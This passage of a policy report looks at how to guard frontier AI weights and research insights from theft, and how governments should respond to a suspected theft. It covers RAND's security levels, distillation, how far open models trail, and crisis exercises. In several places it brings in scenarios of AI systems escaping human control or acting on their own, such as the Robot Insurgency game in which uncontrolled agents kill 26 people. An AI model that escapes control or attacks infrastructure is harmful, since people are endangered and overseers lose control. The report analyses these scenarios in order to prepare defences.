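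The theory also complicates efforts to prevent theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard their weights against terrorists and other rogue actors, but they also want the great powers to agree not to fortify their largest datacenters, so that each stays vulnerable to the other. A datacenter built to RAND's highest security level would be harder to steal from and to sabotage, for largely the same reasons. If China accepted the logic of MAIM, it might take an American rush to that level as a sign that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance. American officials could reply that preventing theft would also keep third countries and criminal groups from misusing the model, which would make China safer too.

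## What tight security costs, and how much it protects

Even perfect protection of a model's weights wouldn't keep its abilities exclusive for long, because competitors can also copy them by distillation, learn the research ideas behind them, or download an open-weight model that has caught up. Security delays competitors, and officials have to weigh that delay against the burdens of tight security, some of which fall on foreign researchers, independent experts, small companies and allied countries.

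### Distillation and leaked ideas

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so isolating the weights doesn't stop it. Chinese developers use American models to write training examples, reveal step-by-step reasoning, clean data and grade the answers of a model in training, according to CNAS. By one outside estimate, three Chinese companies took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. By comparison, DeepSeek refined its R1 model on example answers totaling an estimated 6.4 billion tokens.

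Nobody knows how much distillation helped Chinese developers. Measuring this properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract reasoning. CNAS says this pattern would make equal sense if the models had learned from American models' answers or if their developers had concentrated on the most useful skills.

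A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer blocks for ordinary users. Distillation gives only a partial copy, and it works only on a model that outsiders can query. Protecting the weights therefore matters most before release, while the developer keeps the model for its own research.

A leaked research idea can improve every model a thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights can be run at once but are a single model that will soon be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned the method before its publication could have made all its later models more useful. It would still have needed chips, data and good engineers, so a criminal gang would usually gain more from stolen weights.

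### RAND's levels for protecting research insights

A developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but not an idea that exists in several people's heads, a design document, some code and a chat message. That is why each of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) adds measures to those for protecting weights.

A workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts informed a list of 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out a secret in conversation and learning it from a former employee. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some of the 44, such as exposed passwords and former employees. They were most worried about people, because a researcher can accidentally give away a valuable method at a conference or a party.

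The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means employees learn only what they need for their own work. The table lists some of the measures each level adds.

| Level | Added protection for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research stays within the teams that need it; encrypted messaging; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
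| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of members; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; soundproof rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; reports on personal relationships; review of publications |
| ISL5 | Isolated, hardened sites; nobody works in more than one top compartment; government-style vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site |

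The top level suits AI research poorly because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed on whether the upper ones are worth the disruption. Most of those from intelligence considered shielded, soundproof rooms essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it. No company has published figures on how much ISL4 or ISL5 slows work, so both sides are still relying on professional instinct.

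A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. That would spare most researchers the travel rules and publication reviews, but a foreign service could still learn the company's methods from a careless or dishonest employee.

### How far open models trail closed ones

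Open-weight models limit how long security can keep a capability from others. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first scored as high.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and lists separate results for hacking on its *Open-weight models* page. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking, and CAISI covers several fields. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest estimate comes from a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, which this report cites from a republished Japanese news report.

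| Date | Estimate | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, general index | Mostly 2 to 6 months; about 2 for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

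CAISI's later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, fits this range. CAISI found its general abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model about four months older.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from six to ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one.

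The gap may also be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But its data are imperfect, and some private tests may exaggerate the gap because outside hosting companies run the open models badly. An estimate of four to eight months seems reasonable for most purposes.

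### The chips a thief needs

Stolen weights are useless without hardware to run them. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows roughly how much hardware a very large model needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and is about 1.56 terabytes compressed. Tom's Hardware reports that the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators, and more for a busy service. Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more.

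Any state could get eight accelerators, and a rich criminal group probably could too. Some dangerous uses don't need many more. In October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A thief who stole a better hacking model than GLM-5.3 could do serious damage on a small budget.

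Using a stolen model to speed up AI research takes far more accelerators. If 64 accelerators could run 1,000 AI agents at once, for example, 100,000 agents would need 6,400. The experiments those agents designed would need others, probably many more.

Few thieves have that many chips to spare. CNAS says that export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that worldwide demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. China could still assign chips to a stolen model if its leaders thought the model important enough. Most other states would find it much harder to use a stolen model at large scale, because the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to the National Law Review. But those states could sell the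 file to someone with more chips or publish it.

### Whether a few months matter

Theft may seem hardly worth preventing if open models are only months behind, and some observers think even that lead has gone. The Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding in July 2026, prompting Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

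Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test using 41 recent flaws in the browser software that runs web pages' code. The best closed models gained full control using an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and CAISI warns that Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain because it comes from this one test. Even so, a model can match American models in coding without matching them in the abilities that most worry security officials.

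The published lags also leave out models that developers haven't released. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and Epoch AI's data include no score for Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models matched it four months after release, a thief who copied it on the first day of internal use would be seven months ahead of them.

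Those months could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the model makes the developer's research ten times as fast, so the developer would make as much progress in four months as it used to make in 40. A rival working at the old speed would need more than three years to match that progress, and a rival whose own models made it five times as fast would need eight months. A rival that stole the model would get the tenfold speed-up too.

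In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because research also depends on experiments, and a thief with few chips couldn't run enough of them. Rivals are also starting to use their own models this way. CNAS notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax already claims one of its models helped train itself.

The case for the strictest security is therefore good for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research, or for one whose hacking or weapons skills are far ahead of those of open models, but weak for a model that has been on sale for half a year. Guarding a model with dangerous hacking skills also gives software companies a few months to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools, though this helps only if the companies fix them in that time.

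### Foreign-born researchers

Security rules can fall heavily on foreign staff, as the June 2026 export-control order to Anthropic did.

Supporters of such limits can argue that a foreign government has more power over its own citizens, for example because it can threaten their relatives at home. But citizenship is a crude measure of risk, since spies can also bribe or blackmail Americans. Researchers who lose access may also join a foreign competitor and take years of ideas with them, and RAND's experts considered former employees one of the easiest sources of leaks. There is little evidence on how many researchers would leave, so it is unclear whether the limits would prevent more leaks than they cause.

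Developers can reduce the harm by basing restrictions on people's jobs instead of their nationality. The few people able to copy the weights would go through the strictest vetting. Other researchers would work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy, unless they study the model's internal workings and need direct access to the weights.

### Outside scrutiny and concentrated power

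Secrecy that keeps out spies can also keep out independent experts. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht fears that discussion of the most powerful models will become classified, leaving outsiders unable to correct mistakes. He contrasts this with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. He thinks many people would have been more worried if an overconfident and poorly equipped intelligence agency had investigated instead.

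Every outsider who enters a secure site is another possible source of leaks, so a developer can't admit people freely. It could instead let a few vetted inspectors work on its own machines, through the same interface that most of its staff use. They could then test how a model behaves without being able to copy it. To be useful, they would also need the right to publish their conclusions after someone, preferably not the developer, had checked them for security secrets.

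Employees are another source of information, and Leicht wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, which RAND's scale already includes at ISL2. The publication reviews at ISL4 are more of a problem, since a company could use them to suppress embarrassing findings along with sensitive ones. Allowing appeals to an outside body when a company refuses publication would make that harder.

Leicht is more concerned that each new security measure will give a few officials greater control over AI. He expects the NSA's early access to new models to give officials informal power over releases, because they can delay a launch just by taking longer over their tests. He also thinks a government could make its control permanent by using the best AI to monitor everyone else's chips and software.

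Most of his examples concern who may use or release a model, not how well a company guards its weights. Rules about locks and staff screening give officials much less power than the authority to license sales. The two kinds of control can still merge if the same agency handles both, or if a lockdown leaves only a handful of executives and officials with access to a far more capable model. But a theft would give that model to a foreign intelligence service or a gang, with no oversight, rather than spread the power to the public.

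Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and doesn't expect to stop the trend. He wants to divide the power by keeping civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, building up independent evaluators and having Congress pass at least a basic law soon. He warns against waiting for a crisis to legislate, citing the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

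### Small developers and open models

Small firms have mainly objected to limits on open models. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. A trade group for small start-ups opposed a ban, and within days 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The signers also included large firms such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

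Open models are cheap, and companies can adapt them, as Cursor did when it built its own coding model on a Chinese one. Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open model GLM. But AISI calls the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

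A duty to guard private weights needn't affect any of this if the law exempts small developers. A young company that reaches the frontier could rent space in a datacenter that already meets the standard, which would be much cheaper than building one.

Governments may still have to decide what to do about open models with dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover them so far. Tight security around one developer's model stops protecting the public if another developer publishes an equally dangerous one.

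### Allies who fear being cut off

Other countries worry about losing access to American models. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, both his allies' economies and the American AI companies would suffer. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the order to Anthropic that month cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, and that their contracts gave them no remedy.

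They argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so losing it could make a country more vulnerable to attack. They also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failures still explain most successful break-ins. Few allies can solve the problem by building their own frontier models, because the cost of training the best ones grows two to three and a half times each year.

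Some countries already build on Chinese models. The National Law Review reports that Singapore's national model is now built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates. The reasons may include price and quality as well as fear that the United States will cut off access. But if security rules make American models less dependable, more countries will have a reason to build on Chinese ones, and American developers will lose customers and influence.

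Good security doesn't in itself require denying anyone access. A foreign customer can use a well-guarded model in Texas as easily as a poorly guarded one. Security and access conflict more when a model is under full lockdown, since it would serve few outside users of any nationality. They also conflict more when allies want a copy on their own soil, since each foreign copy gives thieves another site to attack.

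Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, share computing facilities with their neighbours and keep open models in reserve. A guarantee could require notice before a cut-off and exempt hospitals, power companies and cyber-defence agencies from it. For the most sensitive models, the United States could place a copy in an allied country, at one of the small, highly secure sites RAND has proposed for running finished models, with both American and local inspectors present. The host country could then keep using that version in a dispute, although the United States could still refuse to send the next one.

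## Choosing among the measures when a theft is suspected

Suppose US intelligence agencies learn that a foreign state is preparing to steal an unreleased model from a particular developer. They have a likely suspect and a few intercepted messages, but they don't know whether the attacker already has a way in, whether an employee is helping or when the theft will happen. The order in which officials act matters a great deal, because some measures make others harder to use.

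### The first two days

Wasil and colleagues list three steps for the first 48 hours of an emergency in which an AI system is about to escape human control: stop developing the model, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together. The last two steps make just as much sense before a theft. Stopping development helps less because the existing weights can still be stolen, though it avoids creating new checkpoints to guard.

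The agency that intercepted the messages has to decide what the developer may hear. After that, the government mostly depends on the consent of the company's chief executive, because no US law clearly lets an official order a lockdown and the legal authority for an export-control letter would be doubtful.

The developer should close its outgoing connections first. If it starts by cancelling logins, an attacker who is already inside could notice and finish the theft before engineers have cancelled them all. Once the connections are closed, the developer can shorten the access list and require two people to approve any operation on the weights. It should also save its traffic records before it resets any machines, or investigators may never learn how the attacker got in.

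A more drastic option is to switch the model off and keep only encrypted copies on disconnected drives in a guarded room. This nearly eliminates the risk of theft over the network, but it stops all work that needs the model, including research on how to control it.

The attacker will probably notice a full lockdown, because remote staff suddenly can't log in and any employee working for the attacker will hear about it the same day. The attacker might then give up, hurry, or wait for the company to relax. The developer can disguise some steps, for example by calling blocked connections maintenance, but engineers who think the work is routine may do it slowly.

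Diplomats could also deliver a private warning within hours, but they should wait until the developer has blocked the route by which the model could leave its network. Cyber Command can act this quickly only if it already has approval and access to the attacker's computers. Most of the useful work in the first two days therefore happens at the developer's own site.

### The first month

By now the president's senior advisers will have met, and the president can choose between diplomacy and disruption or try to combine them. The two interfere with each other. If operators shut down the attacker's server first, the intelligence agency may lose its source. A diplomat can still confront the attacker's government, but without that source nobody can check whether the government has cancelled the theft. If the diplomat goes first, the hackers have time to move to new servers before the operators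 act.

A private warning should usually come first if the lockdown is working, because the agency can keep listening to learn how the other government reacts. Disruption should come first if the developer has refused a lockdown or if data is already leaving the building, because there is little point in protecting an intelligence source while the attacker copies the file.

The search for an insider creates a similar conflict. FBI agents may want a suspect to carry on as normal so that they can see whom he meets, while the company wants him away from the weights. The company could move him to a project that gives him a plausible reason to stay but no way to copy the model. The company decides what work he does, but it should agree with the FBI on when to move him.

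The developer also has to decide how long the lockdown should last. Researchers will lose patience after a few weeks, and some will look for ways around the rules. If the developer has used the time to gather stray copies of the weights and harden its interfaces, it can restore some access and still be less exposed than before.

### The first year

A developer could complete RAND's SL3 controls within a year, but could reach SL5 only if it had begun preparing years earlier. In that time, Congress could pass a law on emergency lockdowns, and diplomats might get a promise of restraint, although the 2015 agreement with China took more than two years of pressure.

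A security project that takes a year mainly protects the next model, because this year's model will have lost much of its value to a thief by the time the project is finished. The project is still worthwhile, since a state that wanted this year's model will probably want its successor.

The developer's board also has to decide when to release the model. A release would force the company to loosen its tightest limits on outgoing data and would let customers distil the model. If the theft still looks likely, the board may do better to delay the release until the company can check the model's answers for hidden data.

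### How the measures overlap

A small model shows why the value of each measure depends on what else the defenders have done. All its numbers are invented. An attacker can try three routes: the network, an insider and the supply chain. The routes are assumed to be independent, so the chance of a theft is 1 minus the chance that all three fail:

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − network) × (1 − insider) × (1 − supply chain)

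| Measures | Network | Insider | Supply chain | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 5% | 31.6% |
| Disruption | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23.1% |
| Lockdown | 4% | 5% | 5% | 13.4% |
| Lockdown and disruption | 2% | 5% | 5% | 11.6% |

Disruption halves the network risk with or without a lockdown. It lowers the chance of theft by about 8.5 percentage points when used alone, but by only 1.8 points after a lockdown, because little network risk is left. Most of the remaining danger comes from insiders and suppliers, whom an attack on foreign servers doesn't affect.

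Diplomacy could close all three routes at once by getting the attacking government to cancel the operation. If a private warning had a 30% chance of achieving this, which is also an invented figure, it would cut the risk after a lockdown by 4 percentage points, from 13.4% to 9.4%. After a lockdown, diplomacy would reduce the risk less than disruption if its chance of success were below about 13.5%.

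In practice, the routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three depend on whether the attacker has a good map of the developer's systems, so that the weaker routes succeed only when the network route does. The total risk is then the largest of the three numbers. It starts at 20%. Disruption alone lowers it to 10%, while a lockdown lowers it to 5%, and adding disruption to the lockdown does not reduce it further. The routes can also be linked through the defences. An insider who helps to run the lockdown could secretly leave a connection open, and the network risk might then never fall to 4%.

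An attacker can also adapt. If disruption leads him to try harder to recruit an employee, and the insider risk rises from 10% to 15%, the total is 27.3% and disruption has lost half its benefit. If the insider risk rises to 20%, the total is back at 31.6%. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes this kind of shift in a war game the think tank ran, in which an AI agent played China. While the American side was defending a broad range of targets, the agent moved on to logistics software that nobody was protecting.

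That game concerned military supplies, and an AI agent may not behave like an intelligence service. Disruption may still help during a short, dangerous period, because recruiting an employee can take months. But officials should look for signs of a new route as soon as they close an old one.

### If no theft was planned

The warning may be wrong. A hacker might have been boasting, or analysts might have mistaken ordinary spying for a plan to steal weights. Officials have to consider this before they act, because some mistakes are much easier to undo than others.

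A needless lockdown wastes research time that the developer can't recover, even if it restores access within days, and it may drive away some customers. Staff may also take the next warning less seriously. A rival could slow down an American company with little effort by planting false messages about a theft to provoke a lockdown.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the warning is to be true. Suppose a lockdown costs $400 million and a theft would cause the invented losses used earlier, $1 billion for the developer and $20 billion for everyone else. If the warning is true, the lockdown lowers the chance of theft by 18.2 percentage points in the model above, which is worth about $3.8 billion to the developer and society together. The lockdown is therefore worth its cost if the warning has at least about a 10% chance of being true. The developer alone would save only $182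 million, less than half the cost, even if the warning were certain to be true. A government that expects a company to agree quickly should probably offer to cover some of the cost, including after a false alarm.

A mistaken diplomatic warning can do harm that is harder to repair. It may expose an intelligence source for nothing, and the accused government will be less likely to believe the next accusation. If that government did not know the model existed, an American diplomat would also have told it that a particular company had something worth stealing. Diplomats can reduce this risk by describing the suspected hacking without naming the developer or the model.

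Cyber disruption is the most harmful response to a false alarm. Operators may lose access they were using to follow other threats, and they may disable computers belonging to someone uninvolved in any theft. A foreign government may also retaliate for what it sees as an unprovoked attack.

Helping a company with security does the least harm if the warning is wrong, because better locks and a thorough test remain useful. Staff vetting is the exception, because an employee who loses access over a mistaken suspicion may sue or join a competitor. The company should therefore have a way to clear people and return them to their jobs.

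Officials may never find out whether an alarm was false. If nobody steals the model after a lockdown, the defences may have worked or there may have been no plan to steal it. Without an end date, emergency measures could therefore last indefinitely. A sensible rule would lift the most burdensome ones after perhaps 30 days unless new evidence justified keeping them.

### What crisis exercises found

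RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to advise again.

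In Cyber Surprise, the scenario closest to a theft of weights, the Americans are the potential thieves. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that six sessions in 2025 brought together RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials. If the sessions were the usual size, about 60 to 100 people took part.

In the story, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telephone companies, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to China, but the AI might have acted on its own or a third party might be responsible.

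Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their access while they still had it. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. According to Faster, Please!, several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". A foreign service that is losing its access to an American developer during a lockdown might reason the same way, which is another reason to close the outgoing connections first. But the players were imagining an American response, so the exercise is weak evidence of what Chinese officials would do.

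The Robot Insurgency scenario tests how officials respond to an attack when they don't know who is behind it, though it involves no theft. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025 with 50 players, seven of them current or former senior government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

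Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and that many of these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking Beijing to help contain a rogue AI. Players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised. A lockdown before a theft has the same advantage. But the "no-regret" label is too generous, because such steps may still be expensive if the threat isn't real. The players said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have. They also favoured more aggressive action because they were uncertain about further attacks.

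Other exercises suggest that attribution may come too late to be useful. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, a report on seven games, China spreads disinformation about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time. In an exercise about a suspected Russian attack, described in The Republic of Agora (2025), some players were willing to "jump the gun" while others insisted on definite proof. Players worried that waiting would encourage Moscow, but also that allies wouldn't support a strong response without certainty.

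*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. Nobody stole the model, but in the second half an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the ministers could no longer control the danger through FlowGPT's developer. A government would be in much the same position after a theft, because pressure on the original developer can't bring back the stolen copy.

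The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and they had no reliable way to check what the developer told them about its model. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. RAND has run many more games in the series, including 17 in Europe or with European scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. This scenario resembles a theft only in that nobody can recall a virus, or a stolen model, once it spreads.

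These exercises are better at showing what officials would want to do in a crisis than whether those actions would work. The players don't have to live with the consequences, and two hours is too short to find out whether a server stays down or a threat is believed. The scenarios also begin with real attacks, so players have little reason to worry about a false alarm. A more useful exercise for model theft would start with an ambiguous warning and, in some runs, end with the players learning that nobody had planned a theft.

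### Triggers, drills and someone to call

Wasil and colleagues want the government to agree in advance on "triggers" that would activate an emergency plan. Officials in the European exercises lost time because they had no such thresholds. For theft, triggers could depend on the strength of the evidence. One unconfirmed report might lead only to quiet steps, such as a search of the company's traffic records. A report that named a working login would justify blocking most outgoing traffic, and signs of an intruder near the weights would justify a full lockdown. The details should stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below the threshold or set off false alarms.

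The written plan could be short. Wasil and colleagues suggest simple flowcharts and contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides questions for officials to work through when they face AI-enabled cyberattacks, covering diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, the military and intelligence. Officials could adapt these questions to theft fairly easily.

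Drills would show whether the plan works. Defense One (2026) reported that a war game for US lawmakers in July 2026 dealt with AI-enabled attacks rather than the theft of models. The June 2026 memorandum on partnerships with AI companies calls for joint exercises, but it isn't publicly clear whether any have rehearsed a theft of weights.

A good drill would time each step, from the first intercepted message to the blocked connection, and would include lifting the lockdown. Regular drills would also help with secrecy, because if a developer locks down its datacentre for a few hours every month or two without telling staff in advance, an insider can't tell from a sudden loss of access that a real warning has arrived. Each drill takes up some research time, but far less than a month-long lockdown would.

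An employee who has been approached by a foreign intelligence service also needs to know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. The government could add specialists to the existing reporting lines at CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI instead of building a new one.

Governments also need a way to reach each other. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI and that a back channel should be set up beforehand. The AI incident channel the United States and China announced in September 2026 might serve this purpose, though it isn't publicly clear whether either side would use it to discuss a planned theft.

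Wasil and colleagues also want one office to prepare for AI emergencies, modelled on the White House office for pandemics. It would keep in touch with developers, write emergency plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president. Much of this work is now spread across CAISI, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, and no public plan specifies which agency would lead if a theft looked likely. A new office would help only if the NSA had to give it warnings promptly and its head could reach both the developer and the president within hours.

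The office would also need to know what the president was prepared to threaten. Wasil and colleagues suggest announcing in advance that the United States would treat an attempt to steal weights as a threat to its national security. Officials would then not have to work out their position during the crisis, but inaction would be more embarrassing if they later had strong suspicions and no proof.
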